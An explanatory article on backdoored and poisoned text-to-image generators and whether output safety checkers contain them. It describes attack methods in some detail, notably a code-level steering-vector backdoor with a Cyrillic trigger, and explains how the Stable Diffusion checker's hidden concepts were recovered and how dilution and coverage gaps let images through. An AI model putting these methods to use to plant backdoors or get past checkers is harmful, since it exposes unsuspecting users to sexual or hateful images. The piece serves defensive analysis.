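# Do output safety checkers contain poisoned or backdoored image generators?

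## Compromised image generators and the last check before the user

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Midjourney, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Many services pair the generator with an output checker, a separate classifier that inspects each finished image and can block it before the user sees it. The checker's obvious use is to block prohibited images that users request and nudity or gore that the generator produces by accident. But someone may also have altered the generator itself, so that a person who types "a photo of a cat" receives a sexual image or a hateful caricature. A checker that handles ordinary misuse well may still miss such an image. Whether it catches the image depends partly on how the generator works and where the attacker gained access.

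### From a prompt to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a library that runs such models, lists their main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Guided by the embeddings, a large neural network (a UNet in older models, a diffusion transformer in many newer ones) predicts which noise to remove at each step. A scheduler holds the rules for these steps.

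All this happens on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. For a 512-by-512 picture in early versions of Stable Diffusion, the latent consists of 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the pixels. When the noise is gone, a decoder expands the latent into a full image.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, put the process for Stable Diffusion into one line, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

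image = VAE decoder( UNet( starting noise, CLIP(prompt), T → 0 ) )

CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one vector space, first encodes the prompt. The UNet then cleans the starting noise from step T down to step 0. Finally, the variational autoencoder (VAE) decoder produces the pixels.

The output checker is separate from the parts that generate the image. Hugging Face lists it as its own component of the Stable Diffusion pipeline, alongside the text encoder, the UNet and the decoder. It runs after the last denoising step and checks the image regardless of the prompt. The checker that ships with Stable Diffusion 1.x compares the image's CLIP embedding with stored concepts. An attacker can therefore corrupt every part of the generator while the checker still works, but whoever assembles the pipeline can also leave the checker out.

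### Three ways to compromise a generator

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a rare word, an odd character or a common phrase. The terms overlap because an attacker can use poisoning to install a backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors mostly in classifiers, where the trigger produces a wrong label. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) extended them to diffusion models with an attack named BadDiffusion, and its authors knew of no earlier study of this kind.

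The attacker with the least access can only contribute data. Text-to-image models learn from huge collections of captioned images that people have barely checked. An attacker who gets doctored image-caption pairs into such a collection doesn't need access to the model, because the developer unknowingly trains it on them. But the doctored pairs compete with all the unaltered images of the same subject, and the attacker cannot adjust the training or choose which version of the model the developer releases.

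An attacker who controls a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, has a much easier job. Training a generator is expensive, so service owners often download a finished one from a public platform or pay a third party to adapt it. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies the model in this way and has full control of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The attacker fine-tunes the generator on ordinary prompts paired with harmful images, then passes it on as a normal model. Twenty pairs were enough in the paper's tests with hateful memes.

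An attacker doesn't have to fine-tune the whole generator. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Rickrolling the Artist, that retrains only the CLIP text encoder, so that a prompt with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as the attacker's chosen concept. An unmodified UNet then generates the wrong picture from that embedding. Another attack, EvilEdit, edits weights directly and needs neither training nor data.

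A generator with a clean base model can still be backdoored through an add-on. Many users add LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that teach a generator a new style, and *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes a backdoor hidden in an adapter that looks harmless. Hugging Face notes that some legitimate adapters also need a special word to activate them, so a trigger word alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

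SafeTensors, a format for storing weights, prevents a downloaded file from running hidden commands on the user's computer. But it does not protect against weights that encode malicious behaviour, and the platforms share no standard procedure for verifying that a model is intact (*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, 2026).

An attacker can also leave the training data and the learned weights alone and tamper with the program code that runs the model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) had already treated "code poisoning" as a route of its own, through the code that trains a model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, put the backdoor into the code that defines the model, and their method is simple enough to follow step by step. The attacker writes two small sets of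 prompts, one ordinary and one with the wanted concept inserted, nudity for instance. The attacker runs both sets through the text encoder, averages the internal representations of each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, multiplied by a strength factor, is a steering vector s. A few extra lines in the encoder's code then compute

new representation = old representation + s × T(prompt)

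where T is 1 if the trigger is in the prompt and 0 if it is not. Without the trigger the addition is zero and the model behaves exactly like the original, so no test on clean prompts will show anything. An explicit "if" statement that searched for the trigger might catch a reviewer's eye. The attack instead computes T with a smooth function of the kind that fills any neural network's code, one that comes out at almost exactly 1 for a matching token and almost exactly 0 for any other.

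Briglia and colleagues' trigger for image generators was the word "of" spelled with a Cyrillic "о", which looks identical to the Latin letter. They ran 10,481 captions of everyday scenes through three generators, with and without the trigger. The trigger raised the share of pictures containing nudity from 0.8% to 90.5% for FLUX and from 0.6% to 46.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only from 0.3% to 19.3% for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. Another model judged each picture by answering a yes-or-no question, so the figures include that model's mistakes, but such errors could hardly explain the roughly 90-point increase for FLUX.

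The same researchers tested whether engineers would spot the extra lines. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and altered versions of the code for two other models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP, which interpret images. Before any warning, most preferred the altered versions (8 of 14 for one model, 10 of 14 for the other), and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one of the 14 found the backdoor, in one of the two models. The group was small, and a real audit would take longer than five minutes. But the participants were given only the relevant files, which a real reviewer would first have to find among hundreds.

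The tampering can happen even further from the model. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) controls a generator's random starting noise through a compromised software package, while the weights stay identical to the official release.

### The user as victim

*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, treats backdoors and jailbreaks as the two main safety threats to diffusion models. Both end in a harmful image, but the user's role differs. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and words a prompt to get an image that the safeguards should block from a model that is unchanged since its developer released it.

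The attacker who compromised a generator has usually left by the time a user types a prompt. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Wu and colleagues describe how an attacker alters a model and uploads it to a public repository, a company unknowingly builds a service on it, and a user then enters a prompt. Their example is a Jewish user who asks for "a photo of a kippah", the traditional head covering, and gets an antisemitic caricature. The attacker chooses the prompt because the intended victims are likely to type it. The company is also a victim, though it has less at stake than the user.

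This makes prompt filters, a common safeguard, nearly useless. These filters are text classifiers that run before generation. *InGuard* (2026) notes that developers often build them on compact language models such as BERT. A request for a photo of a kippah contains nothing such a filter would flag, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block every honest request on the subject.

*Tuning Just Enough* (2026) assumes that the attacker inserts the trigger into the prompt, so the person typing is not an innocent user. An unwitting user could set off the backdoor only if the trigger were something people write anyway, or something they copied along with a prompt they found online, as could easily happen with a Cyrillic letter. A service can normalise odd characters before they reach the generator, but it cannot strip out ordinary words.

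A jailbreaker can see an attempt fail and reword the prompt, but a poisoner has to choose the harmful picture before the service goes live and may never learn whether it reached a user. This puts the poisoner at a disadvantage against the checker, though a smaller one if the checker is public, because the poisoner can then test pictures against it in advance.

Developers can also screen training data, and auditors can examine a model before release. *InGuard* mentions a detector, FlowGuard, that inspects the half-finished image during denoising and can stop generation early. Briglia and colleagues tested a monitor for abnormal changes between a model's internal layers. It flagged all 500 triggered prompts in Qwen3-VL and 2.6% of clean ones. In BLIP, it flagged 92.4% of the steered queries and about 10% of clean ones. They did not test it on image generators. All of these measures require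 access to the data or the model's internals, and someone with the time and enough suspicion to use it. A small service that downloads a ready-made generator will often have a prompt filter and an output checker, but only the output checker can help when the prompt is innocent.

### Defence in depth and containment

Engineers in hazardous industries use defence in depth, which means placing several protections one behind another so that an accident harms people only if all of them fail. *Successive evolutions of the Defence in depth concept* (Poulat, 2013), a presentation for the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the nuclear version as "consecutive and independent levels of protection". Independence matters because two protections that fail for the same reason protect people little better than one.

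In an image service, the output checker deals with failures from earlier stages. When the generator is compromised, the checker's task is containment, or keeping harmful images from reaching users. This does not repair the generator, which continues to produce harmful images.

A short formula shows what containment depends on:

harmful images delivered per targeted prompt = a × (1 − r × c × d)

The targeted prompt, which may or may not contain a trigger, is the one for which the attacker wants a harmful image. The chance that the generator produces that image when given this prompt is a, and the chance that a checker runs at all is r. Coverage, c, is the share of the harm in categories the checker is built to recognise, and d is the checker's detection rate in those categories.

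Suppose, for example, that users send 1,000 targeted prompts and a is 0.9, close to what Briglia and colleagues measured for FLUX. The generator produces 900 harmful images. If the checker always runs (r = 1), covers this kind of harm completely (c = 1) and detects 95% of it (d = 0.95), it blocks 855 images and 45 reach users, or 4.5% of prompts. If the attacker instead chooses a kind of harm outside the checker's categories (c = 0), all 900 reach users, or 90% of prompts, regardless of the detection rate.

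Because r, c and d multiply, moderate weaknesses in them compound. With all three at 0.9, the checker blocks only 73% of the harmful images, and about 24% of targeted prompts still end in a delivered one. If coverage is 0.5, raising detection from 95% to 100% only lowers the delivered share from about 47% to 45%, so the effort would be better spent on coverage.

The formula leaves out false alarms. A checker that blocked every picture would score perfectly and be of no use to anyone.

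It also assumes that the factors are independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a paper on safeguards for language models, gives the general rule that multiplying two layers' failure rates yields the right combined rate only when the failures are uncorrelated. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) makes the same point about physical safety barriers, where a common cause can disable two at once.

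Using averages in the formula can underestimate how many harmful images reach users. Suppose half of all services download unvetted models and run no checker, while the other half use clean models and always run one. Let a be 0.9 in the first half and zero in the second, with full coverage and 95% detection wherever a checker runs. The averages are then a = 0.45 and r = 0.5, and the formula predicts that about 24% of targeted prompts deliver a harmful image. The true figure is 45%, because only the services with clean models run checkers. Detection rates can mislead in the same way. A checker may catch 95% of the unsafe pictures in a standard test set but only half of those a particular attacker has picked. With a = 0.9 and the checker always running, the delivered share is then 45% rather than the 4.5% implied by the test-set rate.

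## How output checkers decide that an image is unsafe

Coverage and detection rate (c and d in the containment formula) both depend on how a checker works. Some checkers compare a picture with a short list of forbidden ideas. Others are trained on thousands of labelled examples, and the newest take a written policy and answer a question about the picture. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, which dates from August 2022, uses a list. It is old, but its code is public, researchers have studied how it works, and its method is simple enough to follow by hand.

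### The Stable Diffusion safety checker, step by step

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each outputs an embedding, or vector, which is a list of numbers giving the direction and length of an arrow in a space with many dimensions. OpenAI trained the networks together on captioned images so that an image and its caption produce arrows pointing in similar directions. The version inside the checker outputs 768 numbers for each image.

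Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

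Because CLIP places words and pictures in the same space, a developer can describe a forbidden kind of picture in words. The checker's makers ran 17 words and short phrases through the text network and stored the resulting vectors, each with its own threshold. They published no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the code:

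1. CLIP's image network turns the finished picture into a vector, v.
2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between v and three extra vectors, the "special care" concepts. If any of the three exceeds its threshold, the checker sets an adjustment, δ, to 0.01. Otherwise δ is 0.
3. The checker computes the similarity between v and each of the 17 main concepts, subtracts that concept's threshold and adds δ.
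4. If any of the 17 results is above zero, a black picture replaces the original.

As a formula, with cᵢ for the stored vector of concept i and tᵢ for its threshold:

block the image if cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + δ > 0 for at least one i from 1 to 17

Adding δ has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

The code published by Hugging Face (2023) follows this rule but rounds each result to three decimal places, so an excess of less than 0.0005 doesn't count. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses step 2, applying the adjustment when nothing matches, but the paper's main text agrees with the code. The main function in the Hugging Face code returns only a yes or no for each picture and leaves the blacking-out to the surrounding program. Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, quotes earlier code that set every pixel to zero and suggested that the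 user try a different prompt or random seed.

The thresholds for the main concepts run from 0.18 to 0.22. CLIP rarely gives even a picture and its own caption a similarity much above 0.3, so these thresholds are not as low as they look on a scale that goes up to 1.

Suppose the generator produces a photo of a family on a beach. The example below uses the real thresholds but invented similarities.

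| Stored phrase | Threshold | Similarity | Result if δ = 0 | Result if δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "young child" (special care) | 0.22 | 0.231 | +0.011 | not applicable |
| "sexual" | 0.18 | 0.174 | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| "nude" | 0.19 | 0.176 | −0.014 | −0.004 |
| "naked breast" | 0.21 | 0.150 | −0.060 | −0.050 |

In this example, the other 14 main concepts score well below zero. The match with "young child" sets δ to 0.01, which raises the score for "sexual" just above zero, so the checker blocks the photo. If the similarity to "young child" had been 0.21 and no other special-care concept had matched, the photo would have passed. The checker blocks an image when any one main concept scores above zero, and it doesn't add together near misses on several concepts.

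### The hidden concepts

The code contained the 17 vectors but not the phrases behind them. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. But anyone can run guesses through the same text network and check whether the output matches a stored vector. Security engineers call this a dictionary attack, and attackers use it to recover weak passwords from stolen files.

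Rando and colleagues built a dictionary from the 10,000 most common English words, lists of swear words and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the exact phrase. When no single word matched, they looked at the ten closest words and combined them, which is how they found "explicit content", for example. Searching the word lists took about a minute on a graphics card that rents for less than a dollar.

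They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. After publication, they learned that LAION, the organisation behind the training data, had a plain list of the concepts in an obscure public repository. The list confirmed their matches and included the two missing phrases, "naked child" and "visible nipples".

All 17 concepts refer to nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts all describe children. Neither set covers violence, gore or hateful symbols. In the researchers' tests, the checker failed to block pictures of killings and starvation, including pictures of children. The special-care step doesn't help with these pictures because it only tightens the thresholds for sexual content.

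This checker can therefore catch an attack that makes a generator return pornography, the one kind of harm it screens for, but it has almost no coverage of gore or hateful caricatures. The antisemitic caricature in Wu and colleagues' example is unrelated to all 17 phrases, so the checker would block it only by accident.

### Crowded scenes and false alarms

Even sexual content can pass the checker if it takes up only part of the picture. CLIP compresses the whole scene into one vector, so a street with cars, shop fronts and one explicit billboard gets a vector that mostly represents a street. Rando and colleagues call this dilution. In one such scene, about half of the explicit pictures passed.

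The surroundings in a picture can dilute the similarity score of an explicit figure. In a rough model, the picture's similarity to "nude" is a weighted average of the figure, which would score 0.24 alone, and the surroundings, which would score 0.12. If the figure accounts for 80% of what the vector represents, the similarity is 0.216, above the threshold of 0.19. At 30% it is 0.156, and the picture passes. The similarity reaches the threshold when the figure accounts for about 58%. CLIP does not average the parts of a picture this way, so the numbers are only illustrative, but a viewer would find the figure explicit in both cases. Ordinary prompts often describe busy scenes, so dilution can occur without anyone intending it.

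Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would flag the second picture, along with every harmless picture that scores above 0.15. A comment at the line of code that sets the adjustment warns developers of this trade-off. Rando and colleagues suggest cutting a picture into its components and checking each one, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

The checker produces odd false alarms at its normal settings. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of them, though none was explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked nothing. All the blocked pictures exceeded the threshold for "nsfw" (not safe for work), and some were also close to "uncensored" or "18+". CLIP had apparently learned to associate Trump with these terms, which affected the checker. Some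 abstract images matched both a special-care concept and a sexual one. Boykis got a black square when trying to generate a picture of dolphins.

A block from this checker is therefore weak evidence that an image was sexual, and even weaker evidence that someone tampered with the generator.

### Checkers that learn from labelled images

A developer can also train a classifier on images that people have labelled safe or unsafe. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes three widely used classifiers that start from CLIP's image vector, as the Stable Diffusion checker does, but learn the boundary between safe and unsafe from labelled examples.

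Q16 has just two stored vectors. Its developers began with two sentences along the lines of "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", converted them into CLIP text vectors, and then adjusted the vectors until they separated good pictures from bad ones in a database of 2,941 images with moral ratings. Q16 assigns a new picture to whichever vector is more similar:

block the image if cos(v, negative) > cos(v, positive)

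"Morally negative" includes harm, inequality, degradation and deception. Qu and colleagues compared it with the 11 categories in OpenAI's former content policy for the DALL·E generator and concluded that Q16 covers nine, including hate, violence and self-harm. It lacks spam and sexual content, so its coverage is almost the opposite of the Stable Diffusion checker's.

MultiHeaded has five small classifiers, or heads, on top of CLIP, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Each head multiplies the numbers in the picture's vector by learned weights and adds up the products to get a score. The Stable Diffusion checker does nearly the same arithmetic, because a cosine similarity is also a weighted sum. Its weights come from a phrase, while MultiHeaded's come from 800 labelled pictures, which is not many for five kinds of harm.

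LAION's NSFW detector puts a small neural network on top of CLIP, which allows a more complicated boundary between safe and unsafe images than a weighted sum would. It mainly detects nudity and sexual content, and LAION has used it to score the images in its own huge datasets.

Dilution can affect all three to some degree, because a classifier cannot recover a detail that CLIP left out of the vector. Many generators also contain CLIP, so the generator and the checker may share its blind spots.

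NudeNet does not use CLIP. Its detector locates exposed body parts in the picture. One such region is enough to flag the picture, whatever else it shows, so dilution should matter less, although the detector may still miss a very small figure. NudeNet also includes a simpler classifier that judges the picture as a whole, which is the version Qu and colleagues tested. Its developers trained the classifier on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled pictures. Both versions look only for sexual content, so neither is designed to flag a swastika or a corpse.

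Researchers often run Q16 and NudeNet together and count an image as unsafe if either flags it. NudeNet catches sexual content that Q16 misses, but using both produces more false alarms because each program adds its own.

The origin of the training images also matters, because a checker attached to a generator receives only generated images, many of them in painted or cartoon styles that are rare among photographs. Q16, NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real-world images, and only MultiHeaded was trained on generated ones.

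### Vision-language models with a written policy

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. A developer can use one as a checker by giving it the image and the rules and asking whether the image breaks them.

Qu and colleagues asked three general-purpose models, GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, to classify pictures as safe or unsafe. They gave each model three prompts. The first only asked for the classification, the second added definitions of the harm, and the third also told the model to ignore its own definition of unsafe. A small language model sorted the replies into verdicts, and the researchers took the majority verdict. If a model refused to answer, they counted the picture as unsafe because they reasoned that it had triggered the model's safeguards. Checking 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, which is too slow and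 expensive for a busy image service.

Guard models are vision-language models that developers have fine-tuned for safety checks, and many are much smaller. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper by Google's ShieldGemma Team, describes one with 4 billion parameters. Google's *Safer and Multimodal* recommends it as an output filter for image generators. The operator supplies a picture and one policy in plain English, and the model must begin its answer with "Yes" (a violation) or "No". It does not have to commit to either word, because the operator can turn the likelihoods of the two answers into a score:

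score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the likelihood the model assigns to a word. The temperature, T, makes the score more or less extreme, and α pulls it towards one half. If the model gives "Yes" a likelihood of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with T = 1, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 when α = 0 and 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.70 when α = 0.1. A children's app might block images that score above 0.3, while an art site might set the limit at 0.8.

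The model comes with three default policies, for sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as bomb-making or the promotion of terrorism. It has no default policy for hate. The team trained the model on about 10,000 generated images per policy and 120,000 images from the web. A larger model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the images, so the guard model learned to reproduce Gemini's judgement of what breaks the policies.

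In principle, an operator who wants to block hateful images can quickly write a fourth policy for ShieldGemma. Extending the Stable Diffusion checker would require choosing phrases and tuning a threshold for each. But the ShieldGemma Team fine-tuned its model only for the original three policies. It also places images whose harm depends on overlaid text outside the model's scope, which excludes many hateful memes in which a caption turns a harmless photo into an insult.

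There is also evidence that guard models trained on one set of rules struggle with others. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, used an image editor to change only the offending part of unsafe pictures, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled each picture under five policies, ranging from one that allowed almost everything to one that prohibited kissing. Guard models trained under a single policy did well on that policy and far worse on unfamiliar ones, and some had become worse at following instructions in general. The benchmark has only 62 pairs of pictures, and two of its policies are deliberately strange. Adding a sensible rule against hate symbols is a smaller change, but a service owner should still test a new policy on real examples before relying on it.

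Piao and colleagues trained their own model to avoid the problem. The model first learns to describe unsafe content without judging it, then receives rewards for verdicts that match whichever policy it is given. *SingGuard* (2026) presents another guard model that adapts to the operator's policy. In its image-only tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older guard model, recognised pornography fairly well but scored close to zero on weapons.

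### What the makers say their checkers cover

Commercial filters cover more than the Stable Diffusion checker, though coverage can vary considerably between one company's products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a "safety reasoning model" that examines the prompt, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. The card reports tests for sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse and wrongdoing, as well as a group of rarer harms. A separate policy covers biological risks. OpenAI trained the safety model to reason about the intent behind a prompt, but this does not help when the prompt is innocent. The company has since published a card for Images 2.6, according to its *Deployment safety* index page.

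OpenAI also offers outside developers a free moderation model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, but the model applies only six of them to images, all of which concern sexual content, violence or self-harm. Hate and harassment apply only to text, so a developer who skims the list could wrongly assume that the model checks for hateful images.

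Microsoft sells a filter with four categories for images: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released its image filters for general use in March 2025. Its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and "prompt attack", which covers attempts to get around safeguards.

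| Checker | Sexual | Violence or gore | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | yes | no | no | no |
| Q16 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| MultiHeaded | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LAION NSFW detector | yes | no | no | no |
| NudeNet | yes | no | no | no |
| ShieldGemma 2, default policies | yes | yes | no | partly |
| OpenAI moderation model, images only | yes | yes | no | yes |
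| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | yes | yes | yes | not listed |

Checkers differ in what they count as unsafe. ShieldGemma 2's default policy prohibits explicit sexual acts and erotic nudity, so a plain nude may be acceptable, whereas the Stable Diffusion checker has "nude" and "naked" on its list. Amazon explicitly includes cartoons, anime and drawings in its sexual category, and symbols of hate groups in its hate category. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, its filter reads only the first 100 words of any text in a picture.

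An operator's settings can also narrow what a checker blocks. Microsoft grades each picture's severity as safe, low, medium or high, and the operator chooses the level at which blocking begins. Nudity in artwork counts as low and antisemitic imagery as high. A service that blocks only high-severity pictures will therefore stop the caricature from Wu and colleagues' example, if the filter recognises it, but will let through a lot of pornography that Microsoft grades as medium. Microsoft's documentation could also mislead operators, because it describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive setting, although that setting blocks the most.

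Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators, combines several filters. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev*, a copy of the model's official page, says the downloadable model comes with filters for "not safe for work" content and for pictures that infringe intellectual property. On its hosted service for the Pro version, the company adds filters from Microsoft and from Hive, a moderation company, to stop child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images of real people. It also provides a gore filter that developers can adjust.

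Child abuse material often has a separate checker. One common method compares a picture with a database of known illegal images, but it can't detect newly generated pictures because they aren't in the database. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier for new material, which Hive offers with the child-safety organisation Thorn. Hive converts the picture into an embedding, deletes the original so that it never stores illegal images, and runs the classifier on the embedding alone.

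## Whether a checker runs at all

A checker with full coverage and perfect detection still blocks nothing if pictures never reach it. In the containment formula, r is the chance that a checker runs. Within one service, r is usually either 0 or 1, because the pipeline either includes a checker or doesn't. The model's author, the company that runs the service, or an outside developer who rents the company's generator may decide whether to include one. People who run a generator on their own computers make that choice themselves, often without realizing it.

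### A component that comes with the model

Developers often load open generators through diffusers, Hugging Face's software library. A diffusers model is a folder of parts plus an index file that lists them. Hugging Face's *Load pipelines* shows seven parts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the safety checker and a feature extractor, which prepares the finished picture for the checker.

When a developer requests the model by name, the library downloads the folder, checks the index file for the kind of pipeline to build, and loads the listed parts. Anyone who follows the standard example for Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore gets the checker without asking for it. According to Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the pipeline then returns each picture with a yes-or-no flag for whether it contains "not-safe-for-work" content.

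The generator works just as well without the checker. If a developer leaves it out, the library prints a warning not to expose "unfiltered results in services or applications open to the public". Hugging Face strongly recommends keeping the checker on wherever the public has access, and switching it off only to study the model's behaviour or audit its results. But the warning doesn't stop the program, and the people who later use the service never see it. A developer who downloads a model that never included a checker may not see a warning at all.

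Without a checker, the flags come back blank rather than as a "no". The sample output in a forum thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, shows "None" where the flags should be. A service's code has to treat this as "unchecked", because code that only looks for a positive flag will deliver the picture.

Rando and colleagues found that the developers of the first Stable Diffusion added its safety checker only three days before the model's public release. That release came 12 days after the announcement of a controlled release for researchers.

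### Newer pipelines leave it out

Hugging Face's newer *DiffusionPipeline* guide describes the checker as a component for "older Stable Diffusion models", which would exclude Stable Diffusion 3. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still supports a checker, but its index file doesn't list one, so it has none unless the developer adds it.

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion, has no place for a safety checker in its standard pipeline. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL* lists an optional tool that adds an invisible watermark to each picture. The watermark is on by default if the developer has installed the necessary package. It may later help someone establish where a picture came from, but it doesn't keep the picture from the user.

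Hugging Face's component list for FLUX.1 includes no checker, and neither do the three FLUX.2 pipelines in Hugging Face's *Flux2*. The FLUX.2 pipelines return only images, with no flags for a service to check.

Briglia and colleagues tested their code backdoor on three generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 2.1. A developer who loads either of these two in the standard way gets no output checker. On FLUX, about 90% of prompts with the trigger would then produce a picture containing nudity, which the old checker was designed to catch.

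Developers can still add a checker themselves. A reply in another forum thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, gives code for running the old Stable Diffusion checker on SDXL's finished pictures. This works because the checker needs only the pixels, regardless of which generator made them. The old checker's limits still apply, so gore and hateful caricatures would get through.

Many people generate pictures at home with programs such as ComfyUI, where they build the pipeline by connecting boxes, one for each step. An image is checked only if the user, or whoever shared the workflow, included a checker. People who generate pictures alone may leave it out because they see no point in filtering their own requests, even though a poisoned generator can produce pictures they didn't request.

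### A count of checkers in 23,947 models

The only large count of checkers covers models that advertise harmful uses. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model-sharing websites, called hubs, with 99 terms such as "NSFW" and "weapon". From the descriptions of the results, the language model GPT-5 selected models whose creators offered something that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. This left 23,947 models, counting different versions and copies on different hubs separately.

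"Harmful" is a broad label here. About 76% of the models offered sexual content and 38% infringed intellectual property (many did both), while 4% offered violence or horror and one was for hate. Two of the earliest models just draw Naruto and Pokémon characters. GPT-5, which sorted the models, had a precision of 88% in a human check of 500 of them, and in one case it mistook a warning against political misuse for an offer of it.

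Wang and colleagues found the Stable Diffusion safety checker in only 45 models. Eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

All 45 models that included the checker were checkpoints, meaning full sets of model weights. They made up about 4% of the 1,141 checkpoints in the collection. The other 22,806 models were LoRA adapters, which run inside someone else's pipeline and depend on whatever checker that pipeline has. Including them would lower the share to 0.2% and make the practice look even rarer than it was.

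Many of the 1,096 authors probably started from a model that had no checker, so the count doesn't show that they all removed one. Of the 22,135 models with a disclosed base, only 4,812 (22%) were built on Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x, whose standard pipeline has a place for this checker. The most common base was Illustrious, a descendant of SDXL. Wang and colleagues don't report the checkpoints' bases separately, so it's unclear how many of the 1,141 could have included the checker in the usual way.

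A bigger problem with using these figures to judge the risk from poisoned generators is that someone who publishes a model for making pornography has an obvious reason to leave out a filter that blocks it. Someone who publishes a model for landscapes or product photos has no such reason, and a poisoner will pose as that kind of publisher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a search based on descriptions can miss models whose publishers hide their intent.

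The same search also found 5,001 image generators that GPT-5 didn't class as harmful. The paper doesn't report how many of these have a checker. That count would have allowed a comparison, though a poor one, because these models also turned up in searches for suspicious terms. There seems to be no published measurement for ordinary models.

As a rough guess from the standard pipelines, the share of models built on SDXL or FLUX that come with this checker is probably close to zero, whatever their authors' intentions. The share could be much higher among descendants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because an honest author who keeps the standard pipeline will pass the checker on.

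SDXL models normally come without a checker, which helps a poisoner because nobody will be suspicious when one is missing. A missing checker would be slightly more conspicuous in a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the poisoner can keep the checker and choose a kind of harm that it doesn't cover.

### Hosted services

Most users generate pictures through an app rather than downloading a model. The app's developer may rent the generator from another company through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. That company could check every picture, but it may let the app's developer decide whether to check.

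Runware, one such company, lets developers turn content checking on or off. Checking slows generation and adds a small charge. A developer who expects abuse may be willing to pay. The developer of a greeting-card app, whose users ask for images of kittens and balloons, has less reason to, yet this is the kind of app where a poisoned generator would do its damage. Wang and colleagues found that Runware offered 3,928 of the models in their collection. The company doesn't disclose how much people use them.

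Black Forest Labs lets developers who use its hosted Pro version adjust or remove the gore filter, but not the filters for child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, according to NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*, a page for one of the FLUX models. So r can differ between kinds of harm within one service, and a poisoner would do best with a kind that developers tend to leave unfiltered.

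Models from doubtful sources also end up in software that other people build, including software with no harmful purpose. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used models from their collection. Only 15 of the projects were designed for harmful services. Most of those that the researchers could classify were ordinary tools, such as workflow programs, notebooks and image editors. The researchers don't report how many of the projects add their own checker.

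### Who controls the checker when the author is malicious

Suppose a small company builds a photo app around a generator downloaded from a stranger who has poisoned it. If the company relies on the checker included in the download, the stranger controls both the generator and its safeguard. The stranger writes the download's index file, so they can leave the checker out or supply a doctored one under the usual name.

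Inspecting the download once isn't enough, because the diffusers library fetches the latest version of a model's folder by default, and the author may have changed the folder since the inspection. A company can avoid loading a changed version by using a local copy, which Hugging Face says won't receive later changes.

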